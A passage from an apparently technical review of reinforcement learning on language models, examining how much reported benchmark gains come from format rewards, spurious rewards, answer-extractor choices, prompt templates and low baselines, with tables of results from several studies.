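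Their format reward was 1 whenever the scoring program could extract a final answer and 0 otherwise. They also trained the model without any reward, using only an *entropy bonus*, which encourages variety in the choice of each token. In another run, they replaced the answer to the sail problem with 929725, which the model almost never produces, so only the other training terms, including the entropy bonus, had any effect. The second column of scores is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

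| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Entropy bonus alone, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy reward, one problem with the answer 929725 | 64.4 | – |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Format reward, one problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Accuracy reward, one problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Accuracy reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Four kinds of training without a usable correct answer all brought the model to about 64% on MATH-500. The format reward added about 29 points on MATH-500 and 11 on average across benchmarks. Training on one problem with the correct answer added a further 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. This further gain probably didn't come from boxing more answers, because Wang, Yang and colleagues found similar proportions of boxed outputs in both runs. Accuracy on several benchmarks also kept rising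 after the proportion of boxed outputs had levelled off.

The extra gain depended on the problem. Training with an accuracy reward on only the last step of the sail problem, finding the cube root of 2048, gave 65.4% on MATH-500, no better than the format reward. The researchers suggest that the full problem helps more because it takes several steps of reasoning.

In the accuracy-reward run by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the model learned to give more correct answers, not just to put answers it was already writing elsewhere into the box. They checked this by having another language model, QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in each output. Before training, QwQ-32B found it in 35.8% of outputs, while the ordinary scoring program marked 36.0% correct. The two figures stayed within about a point of each other for most of training, with a largest gap of 3.4 points at step 20. *Same Answer,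 New Box* looks for correct answers outside the box in released models.

The untrained model often didn't reach an answer. Only 60% of its outputs on MATH-500 contained a box, and about 40% ended in repetition, so the repetitive outputs were probably mostly the ones without a box. If the additional boxed outputs were right as often as the original ones, they would explain about 22 of the 29 points gained with the format reward. Most of this isn't format gain in the strict sense, since the number of correct answers rises. But the model may just be finishing more of the solutions it starts, without having become better at mathematics.

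A good example in the prompt can produce much of the same improvement. Wang, Yang and colleagues placed the sail problem and a solution written by the model before each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, compared with 79.2% after training on that problem. Four standard examples from Qwen's developers raised it only to 59.2%, so the kind of solution in the prompt mattered a great deal.

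### Random and wrong rewards

A format reward encourages something useful, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have taught it nothing or misled it. One assigned 1 or 0 at random. Another used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They also tested a majority-vote reward, based on the most common of 64 answers, and a format reward for any non-empty box. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen's default prompt.

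| Reward | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | 76.4 | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | 73.6 | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 |

The format reward's measured contribution depends on when training stops. At step 150, it had produced about three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and the model's score was close to the one Xin and colleagues reached. The score then fell by about 8 points, and by step 300 the format reward's gain was less than half of that from correct answers and smaller than that from random rewards. Perhaps the reward no longer constrained the model once nearly every output had a box, since a careless solution scores as well as a careful one.

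Other model families mostly did not show these gains. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with the format and wrong-answer rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models stayed about the same or got worse with nearly all the uninformative rewards. Both OLMo2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. This agrees with the lower shares that Xin and colleagues found for Llama and Mathstral, although their Llama model had mathematical mid-training and improved much more.

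Researchers have proposed several explanations for the Qwen results. Training may correct the format of the model's output, help the model recall answers to test questions it saw in pretraining, or strengthen a style of solution that the model already favours and is good at. These explanations can all be true at once, and most of the tests provide evidence about more than one of them.

### A starting score that was too low

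The simplest objection is that the 49.4% starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with results from standard evaluations of the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives this model a starting score of 64.3%, about 15 points above the reported 49.4%. Against that higher baseline, rewarding correct answers adds 14 points by step 300 and random rewards add 6.5, while the format-trained model finishes a point below it.

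Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model was very sensitive to its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that replacing Qwen's default prompt with irrelevant text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. The resulting score of about 68.8% is almost exactly what Liu and colleagues measured with no template.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards and found that Qwen-Math's gains came largely from adapting to the template. The trained models' scores converged on the score the untrained model achieved without a template. Llama did not benefit from these rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, most of the gain from the format reward also comes from adapting to the template. At its best recorded point, the format-trained model scored about 2 points above the untrained model with no template, while the model trained on correct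 answers scored 9 points above it.

### Remembered test questions

Template repair doesn't explain why the model performed so well without a template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found signs that Qwen-Math had seen MATH-500 questions in pretraining. This would fit the suspicion that Alibaba trained on questions joined to their answers. If the model has memorized a solution, training on even a random reward might make it more likely to output that solution.

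Remembered answers are unlikely to be the main reason that the format reward works, because it also helps on benchmarks that Xin and colleagues consider uncontaminated. In their tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math, the average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the accuracy reward. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025 give weaker support. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, though even 4.5 points is less than two problems on AIME.

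*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that it says cause a switch from reasoning to recall during training with spurious rewards. To choose questions for these tests, it treats as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion is weak because an answer also changes from wrong to right when the model stops repeating itself and finishes a sound solution. The internal changes may be real, but selecting questions this way can't distinguish recall from format repair.

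Recall may well inflate the gains on MATH-500, but it isn't necessary for a gain, since other researchers have found gains that recall explains poorly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. It also mentions opposing results by Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

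### A preference for Python

Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards made code more common.

In the run rewarded for format alone, the number of solutions with code rose from 325 to 466 out of 500 by step 150. The model switched from plain language to code on 152 questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. These questions account for about three-quarters of the run's net gain in correct answers. In the run rewarded for correct answers, only 237 solutions contained code at step 150, yet the overall score was higher, so that run had also improved the model's reasoning in plain language.

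To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every reply with a statement that it would solve the problem in Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

When they changed the format reward to require a box and forbid Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, even though it could still learn to box its answers. The rule also pushed the model away from writing Python, the style in which it was most accurate, and that loss could have cancelled the benefit of more boxes. The result may therefore not count against format repair. On an OLMo2 model that used code often and badly, the ordinary format reward had lowered the score, while the version that forbade Python raised it by 8.9 points.

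The comparison between solutions with and without code has a similar weakness. If plain-language solutions were more likely to end in repetition, part of the advantage of code would come from finishing the solution more often. Shao and colleagues do treat code as only one example of a useful habit, and name less repetition as another.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two of the paper's tasks, where the model almost never used code before or after training. A preference for Python therefore can't have caused those gains, though other habits might have.

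### How noise could strengthen a habit

A format reward can strengthen a habit because outputs with that habit may be more likely to earn the reward. Random rewards don't depend on the output, so each output's advantage is zero on average, and the updates should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, the limit GRPO places on how much one step can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to write, such as Python. When they removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they propose clipping bias as the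 explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect improved capability.

Chen and colleagues dispute this. They derive a bound on the bias from clipping and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers to reward by accident.

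The format result doesn't depend on clipping, whether or not the random-reward result does. Xin and colleagues set up their training so that clipping should have had no effect, and then also switched it off in a run with the format and length rewards. The model still averaged 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with clipping on and 36.6% without training.

### Nonsense questions with a real instruction

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the prompt's role. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B from partway through mid-training, using random rewards on questions made of random tokens. In one condition, the prompt kept its question and answer labels and its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the entire prompt was random tokens. They then tested the model on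 new, program-generated arithmetic word problems that it could not have memorized.

The model scored 20.5% before training. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. With random tokens alone, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither condition included a problem to solve or a reward containing any information about correctness, so the difference must come from the instruction and labels. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

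This is probably because the instruction prompts the model to write something like a worked solution, even to a meaningless question. Random updates can then make that behaviour more reliable by chance. However, the best of 32 runs is a generous measure. Random rewards may reveal what a model can do, but they are not a dependable way to train it. When Mao and colleagues trained 12 mid-training versions of OLMo-2 on real questions with random rewards, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

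The model's earlier training matters too. Mao and colleagues took one version of OLMo-2 from the end of pretraining and another from just after the start of mid-training, then trained both on identical outputs with identical random rewards. When the outputs came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. In each comparison, both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference.

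With rewards for correct answers, the version from the end of pretraining improved by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, so it could learn the task quickly when the reward contained the right information. Random rewards on its own fresh outputs added only 4.3 points. After a little mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Mao and colleagues leave open what the model learns in such runs. It may be starting to combine its knowledge and skills, or it may only be finding a more reliable way to write out solutions it could already produce. They propose measuring pass@k before and after training with random rewards to help distinguish these possibilities.

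## Re-scoring released models: better answers or answers in the expected place

The experiments with format rewards show how much training on form alone can raise a score, but not how much of a released model's gain comes from form when the model was trained for correct answers. Zongye Lyu measured this in *Same Answer, New Box* without training any models. Lyu generated outputs from base models and from the zero-RL models trained from them, scored the outputs with answer extractors from public code, then scored them again with a different extractor. Because the text stays the same, any difference between the two results must come from the extractors.

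### One answer, two scores

ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, includes one about the average speed of a girl who runs 100 metres. Qwen2.5-7B ends its output by saying in plain text that the correct answer is B. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained from it in *SimpleRL-Zoo* ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the first one wrong, so it records an improvement even though the answer hasn't changed.

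To measure how often this happens, Lyu compares two gains. Let *h* be a public extractor and ω a *fixed extractor*, which accepts an answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. With *A* for accuracy and the extractor as its subscript, the two gains are

$$G_h = A_h(\text{trained}) - A_h(\text{base}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_\omega = A_\omega(\text{trained}) - A_\omega(\text{base}).$$

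The first is the *reported gain* and the second the *fixed-extractor gain*. The format gain is the difference between them, and the *format share* is that difference as a fraction of the reported gain:

$$\text{format gain} = G_h - G_\omega, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{G_h - G_\omega}{G_h}.$$

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, an extractor that reads only the box gives a gain of 30.6 points for this pair of models. The fixed extractor gives 9.8. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Other extractors give quite different results on exactly the same outputs:

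| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor counts an output as wrong if it finds no clearly stated answer, which happened in 56 of the base model's outputs and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the base model had copied the whole option on a separate line. When language models graded the answers to a sample of 80 of these questions, both models scored 90%. For this pair and test, nearly the whole reported gain may be format gain.

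### Moving the answer into the box

The main result covers four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and its trained version. Three of the trained models come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The fourth, SimpleRL-Zero, comes from the same group and also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lyu tested the pairs on ARC-Challenge, on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models had trained on mathematics, so researchers would normally take a gain on these tests as a sign that training had improved more general abilities.

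Lyu defines a comparison as one pair evaluated on one test with one prompt and one public extractor. Across 46 comparisons, the average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced this result. No person has checked the outputs, but two Claude models read 2,720 of them and recorded the final answer letter in each, and a third Claude model resolved their disagreements. None of the three was given the answer key or told which model had written an output. Where the fixed extractor had found an answer, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers that the extractor had missed, and those were right more often in the trained models' outputs, so the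 format share is 77% by their readings.

The explanation is that the base models boxed their answers less often. Among outputs with an answer the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Nearly all the base models' other answers came after phrases such as "the answer is". Outputs cut off by the token limit before reaching a box don't account for the difference, which was wider on questions where neither model hit the limit (34.7% against 81.9%).

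Mathematics problems without answer options gave a very different result. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, at least 96% of the readable outputs from both base and trained models contained a box. The average gain was 9.7 points with the extractors that read only the box and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. So on the kind of problem these models trained on, almost none of the gain came from moving answers the base model already gave into the box. Wang, Yang and colleagues likewise found hardly any correct answers outside the box in their own training run.

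However, the method counts only one kind of format problem. If a base model rambles until it runs out of tokens, there is no answer to extract, so learning to finish counts as giving better answers. Lyu saw this in a pilot on MMLU with a different prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor gave none in 24%. When they did give a readable answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The format share was only 31%, because most of the 18-point reported gain came from answering more often. The format share therefore covers job 3 of instruction tuning, putting the answer in a predictable place, but not jobs 1 and 2, answering and stopping.

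### Where the 82% does not hold

The 82% depends on the extractors as much as on the models. The two extractors that read only the box account for 89% of the reported gain in the calculation. The format share was 56% on the comparisons where the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found a clear gain, and 85% and 83% on those where the two box-only extractors did. Applying the box-only extractors to these three tests was mostly Lyu's choice, as were the two prompts. The share is 79% with the prompt that asks for a boxed letter and 86% with the one that doesn't.

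The calculation also excludes comparisons without a clear reported gain. This is reasonable because a share of a near-zero gain means little, but it favours extractors that find large gains, which tend to be those that read only the box. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

The figure also does not apply to the gains that developers have published. Zeng and colleagues report higher MMLU scores after training and take them as evidence that the models generalize. The table lists those gains beside the ones Lyu measured using the prompt for boxed answers.

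| Base model | Published gain | Box-only extractor | Fixed extractor | Qwen2.5-Math extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +18.6 | +31.8 | +3.8 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.4 | +28.4 | +5.8 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +6.6 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −4.6 |

None of the extractors reproduces the published gains. Zeng and colleagues used their own prompts, random sampling and a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math code, whereas Lyu always took the most likely token. Separating the published gains into format and content would require generating new outputs under the original conditions. The same analysis would be worth doing for other releases. In 18 releases of reasoning models, Lyu found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics, at least 13 of which relied on extracting answers from generated text.

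The result also did not hold on a larger model. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, another reinforcement learning recipe. Over nine comparisons, the gain totaled 94.0 points with the public extractors and 2.0 points less with the fixed extractor, a format share of 2.1% (95% interval about −19% to 20%). Before generating the outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below.

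Better formatting could add little to this pair's gain, because the 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one. Without that request, even the trained model used a box in only 14.8%. The pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and developer, so we can't tell from this result which of these matters. The result does suggest that the share of the gain due to format depends largely on how the base model already formats its answers.

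A fixed extractor can also fail. In a 100-question pilot on Llama-3.1-8B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, training moved answers out of the places that Lyu's extractor searches. The extractor could extract answers from 80 of the base model's outputs but only 53 of the trained model's, so it scored the trained model 19 points lower. Among the outputs with extracted answers, the trained model was slightly more accurate. A box-only extractor measured no change because neither model wrote a box that it could parse.

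### Strict and lenient scores on training runs

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern by scoring their own training runs twice. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute.) They trained instruction-tuned models for 100 GRPO steps and tested them on GSM8K. Their strict scorer reads only a number after four hash signs, the format the prompt requests. Their lenient scorer reads the same number, but takes the last number in the output if there is none after the hash signs. The final column applies Lyu's formula to their results, with the lenient scorer in place of the fixed extractor.

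| Model and prompt | Strict score before and after | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1 → 75.4 | +4.6 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrased | 54.4 → 74.5 | +3.9 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one example | 55.5 → 72.3 | +3.6 | 78% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2 → 41.5 | +5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B, default | 65.6 → 85.4 | +4.1 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7 → 91.6 | −0.2 | 101% |

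Rephrasing the prompt raised the smallest Qwen model's score by 43 points before any training, which cut its apparent gain from training from 64 points to 20. Under lenient scoring, the gain was about 4 points with every prompt. Instruction tuning evidently hadn't taught these models to use every answer format on request, so gains from learning the format aren't limited to base models.

The last number in an output may not be the model's final answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had people judge the final answers in three settings. Gains under strict scoring were again larger than gains in correct answers.

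### Formatting features inside the network

If training mostly changes how a model presents its answers, the change should also be visible in its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large set. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a paragraph break. The team trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and every saved checkpoint together, so each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

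The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. The reward was 1 for a correct answer inside answer tags or a box and 0 otherwise. Over 600 steps of GRPO, only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in the layer closest to the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. The features that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

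These changes could have been a side effect of training, so Du and colleagues also added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations during generation, without changing its weights. In the table, "strict" scoring counts only correct answers in the rewarded form, while "lenient" scoring counts correct answers in any form. The last column gives the share of outputs with tags or a box.

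| Model | Strict | Lenient | In rewarded form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Adding the features had about the same effect as the training, but adding random directions did not. By Lyu's formula, nearly three-quarters of the strict-score gain from reinforcement learning was format gain. The confidence intervals for the three lenient scores overlap widely, so the small differences between those scores mean little. The abstract says adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain from training, less than the table implies. The features also have to be added at the right strength, since doubling it reduced the strict score to zero.

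Most of the improvement on a different test also came from format. After training on GSM8K, a model's strict score on MATH-500 rose by 13 points and its lenient score by only 3. This resembles Lyu's result outside mathematics, although GSM8K and MATH-500 are both math tests.

Longer training did improve the answers. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the starting model in that test. By then 98.3% of outputs had the rewarded form, so the strict and lenient scores were the same. Format still accounted for about 70% of the total gain, but once nearly every output has the right form, further improvement has to come from better answers.

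A small set of features also seems to support arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a control set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Adding features to the base model could therefore reproduce the new formatting, but not most of the new arithmetic. This evidence comes from a 1.5B model, and similar removal tests at 3B and 7B were inconclusive.

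### Giving both models the same prompt

Re-scoring finds answers that a base model wrote in the wrong place, but it can't recover answers that a poor prompt kept the model from writing. Researchers have to control the prompt to account for those.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, compared base and zero-RL models question by question. They call a question reachable if at least one of up to 200 sampled outputs is correct, so the share of reachable questions is pass@k with *k* = 200. In four comparisons on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and DART-Math, every question that a model newly answered after training was already reachable for its base model.

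They then gave the trained model the reachable questions that the base model had not answered by default, first with the trained model's own prompt and then with the base model's.

| Test | Questions | Answered with own prompt | Answered with base model's prompt | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41% |
| DART-Math | 85 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 50% |

Roughly half of the newly answered questions therefore depended on the prompt. Lyu, Chilaka and colleagues (2026) also found that part of the gain remains when the prompt format is controlled. The numbers behind the DART-Math row are small, at 24 questions and then 12. An unfamiliar prompt may also have made the trained model reason less well, as templates did with the Qwen base models, so the part of the gain that disappeared isn't necessarily all due to format.

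The finding about reachable questions is harder to interpret. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k for the same purpose, since an average score can underestimate a model that needs several attempts at a hard problem. Pass@k is a good check on claims that training created a new ability. But a model that goes from solving a problem once in 200 attempts to solving it nearly every time has improved in a way that matters to users, and the improvement may have nothing to do with where it writes the answer. Du and colleagues looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time.

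Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to make the comparison fair by preparing every model for the test. They used reinforcement learning to train each model first on one example with its answer, then on the test questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the base model by an average of 27 points. After this preparation, the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained on R1's outputs, stayed ahead.

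Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. But their preparation is also reinforcement learning, and the base model they use responds well to it. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on a single problem, an accuracy reward raised the score much more than a format reward did, so even the first stage can teach more than format. The result shows that the base model can catch up quickly with little outside information, but it doesn't separate what the model learns about presentation from what it learns about solving problems.

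### Base-model scores that were too low

A gain also looks too large if researchers underestimate the base model's starting score, as happens with a mismatched template. In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues published a comparison of starting scores in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning, including those by Shao and colleagues and by Wang, Yang and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a base-model score well below the one in Alibaba's own publications or in an independent evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored below that second score. Chandak and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the low starting scores: an unsuitable prompt format, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature, a low token limit and a lack of worked examples.

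Some of the higher scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models were tested without them. Chandak and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but they still treat prompting with examples as the minimum that training should beat, since it requires no training. Du and colleagues tested both approaches. On GSM8K, examples alone raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. So examples could replace nearly all of the gain from training on the easier test, GSM8K, but only about a third of the gain on MATH-500.

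A reader commenting on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the essay's summary on the forum LessWrong, defended the 49% starting score that Shao and colleagues had reported, saying it seemed believable because Alibaba itself gave only 55.4%. The essay's writers replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH test, while their 64.3% was for MATH-500, and that two other projects, one of them *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had measured about the same as they had on MATH-500.

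The same reader's stronger objection was that the essay compares a base model's score from one evaluation with a trained model's score from another. If the better evaluation would have added 15 points to both models, the gain from training would be just as large as the papers claimed. The reply was that all the models should ideally be tested again under the same conditions, but that the papers had apparently not released their trained models. It also restated the essay's main point by asking whether training has improved a model's reasoning if better sampling settings can raise accuracy as much. The reader came away thinking that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker criticism than saying that the conclusions are wrong.

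Lyu's method avoids this objection because it applies the same extractor to both models' outputs. It needs only the stored outputs, which Chandak and colleagues had asked researchers to publish along with their trained models.

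## Requests outside the training format

Most of the experiments so far tested models on much the same task as in training, which was to solve a problem and put the answer in a specified place. Instruction tuning also prepares a model for many other kinds of requests (job 5), and this is where the two methods differ most. Instruction tuning presents thousands of different instructions, while R1-Zero's training repeated the same four sentences in more than 300,000 prompts.

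### Small gains from a low start

A common test of this ability is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) gives examples such as requests for certain keywords, a particular language or a reply in JSON format. Under the strictest scoring, a reply passes only if it meets every such instruction in its prompt. The program doesn't measure quality, so a bad poem with the right number of paragraphs passes.

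Zeng and colleagues gave IFEval to all ten *SimpleRL-Zoo* models before and after their training on mathematics.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 21.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.5 | 16.3 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 17.4 | 23.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.6 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.2 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
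| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.1 | 17.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.9 | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |

All ten models improved, by 5.9 points on average, although their training on mathematics never rewarded them for following any other kind of instruction. A three-point gain on 541 prompts could be noise, but gains in all ten models are unlikely to be. So zero-RL on a single format doesn't have to make a base model worse at following instructions, and in these runs it helped a little.

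The models may simply have learned to stop after answering, though, rather than to follow instructions. Stopping there would make them less likely to break a word limit or miss a required closing phrase. This is only a guess, because Zeng and colleagues don't break the scores down by type of instruction.

The final scores are also low. *VerIF* (2025) reports 71.5 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 72.6 for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Zero-RL closed about 9% of the gap to those scores for Qwen and 16% for Llama. Test conditions may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of 45 points or more.

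Zero-RL models follow instructions no better when the instructions come with mathematics problems. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) attached one to three checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase, to each of 420 problems. Hu and colleagues' Open-Reasoner-Zero models followed all the instructions in 13.6% of cases at 7B and 15.5% at 32B. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, trained from the same Qwen base model with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, did so in 42.6%.

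Fu and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show that zero-RL made models worse at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning isn't enough by itself to make a model follow instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, followed them in only 9.1% of cases. The variety of requests in training may matter more than whether training included a fine-tuning stage.

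### A trained habit against a new request

Training that rewards one format might make a model lose its ability to follow requests for another. Chang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model followed a prompt to put its answer after four hash signs in 95.5% of its GSM8K outputs, and a prompt to put its answer in a box in 99.8%.

They then trained the base model with a prompt and a reward that both required the answer in a box, and trained a matching version with hash signs instead. They repeated both runs with five random seeds and tested every trained model on requests for each format. The table shows how the box-trained models formatted their answers when the prompt asked for hash signs, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

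| Box-trained model | Used hash signs as asked | Used only a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.5% | 2.4% |
| Seed 83 | 60.1% | 39.7% |
| Seed 84 | 25.6% | 74.3% |
| Seed 85 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Seed 86 | 59.5% | 40.2% |
| Seed 87 | 21.1% | 78.7% |

In four of the five runs, the model became much worse at following a request it had handled well, and in nearly every failure it put its answer in the box used in training. The fifth run, which differed only in its random seed, improved slightly. The pattern was the same with two rewordings of the request on a sample of 300 questions, so it doesn't depend on one exact phrase.

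The hash-trained models, by contrast, used a box in over 99.5% of outputs when asked. The model was probably more inclined to use a box than hash signs from the start. Training on the box made that tendency dominant, whereas training on hash signs added a second format without removing the first. In another test, an OLMo-2 model could already follow requests for JSON and XML well before any training on them, and training on one hardly affected its use of the other. Training on one format therefore risks this conflict, but it does not occur in every model.

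Chang and colleagues also tested the seed-83 models on MATH-500. Here the lenient score comes from a program that searches the whole output.

| Model | Hash request, strict | Hash request, lenient | Box request, strict | Box request, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| Box-trained | 42.6 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| Hash-trained | 51.8 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 76.8 |

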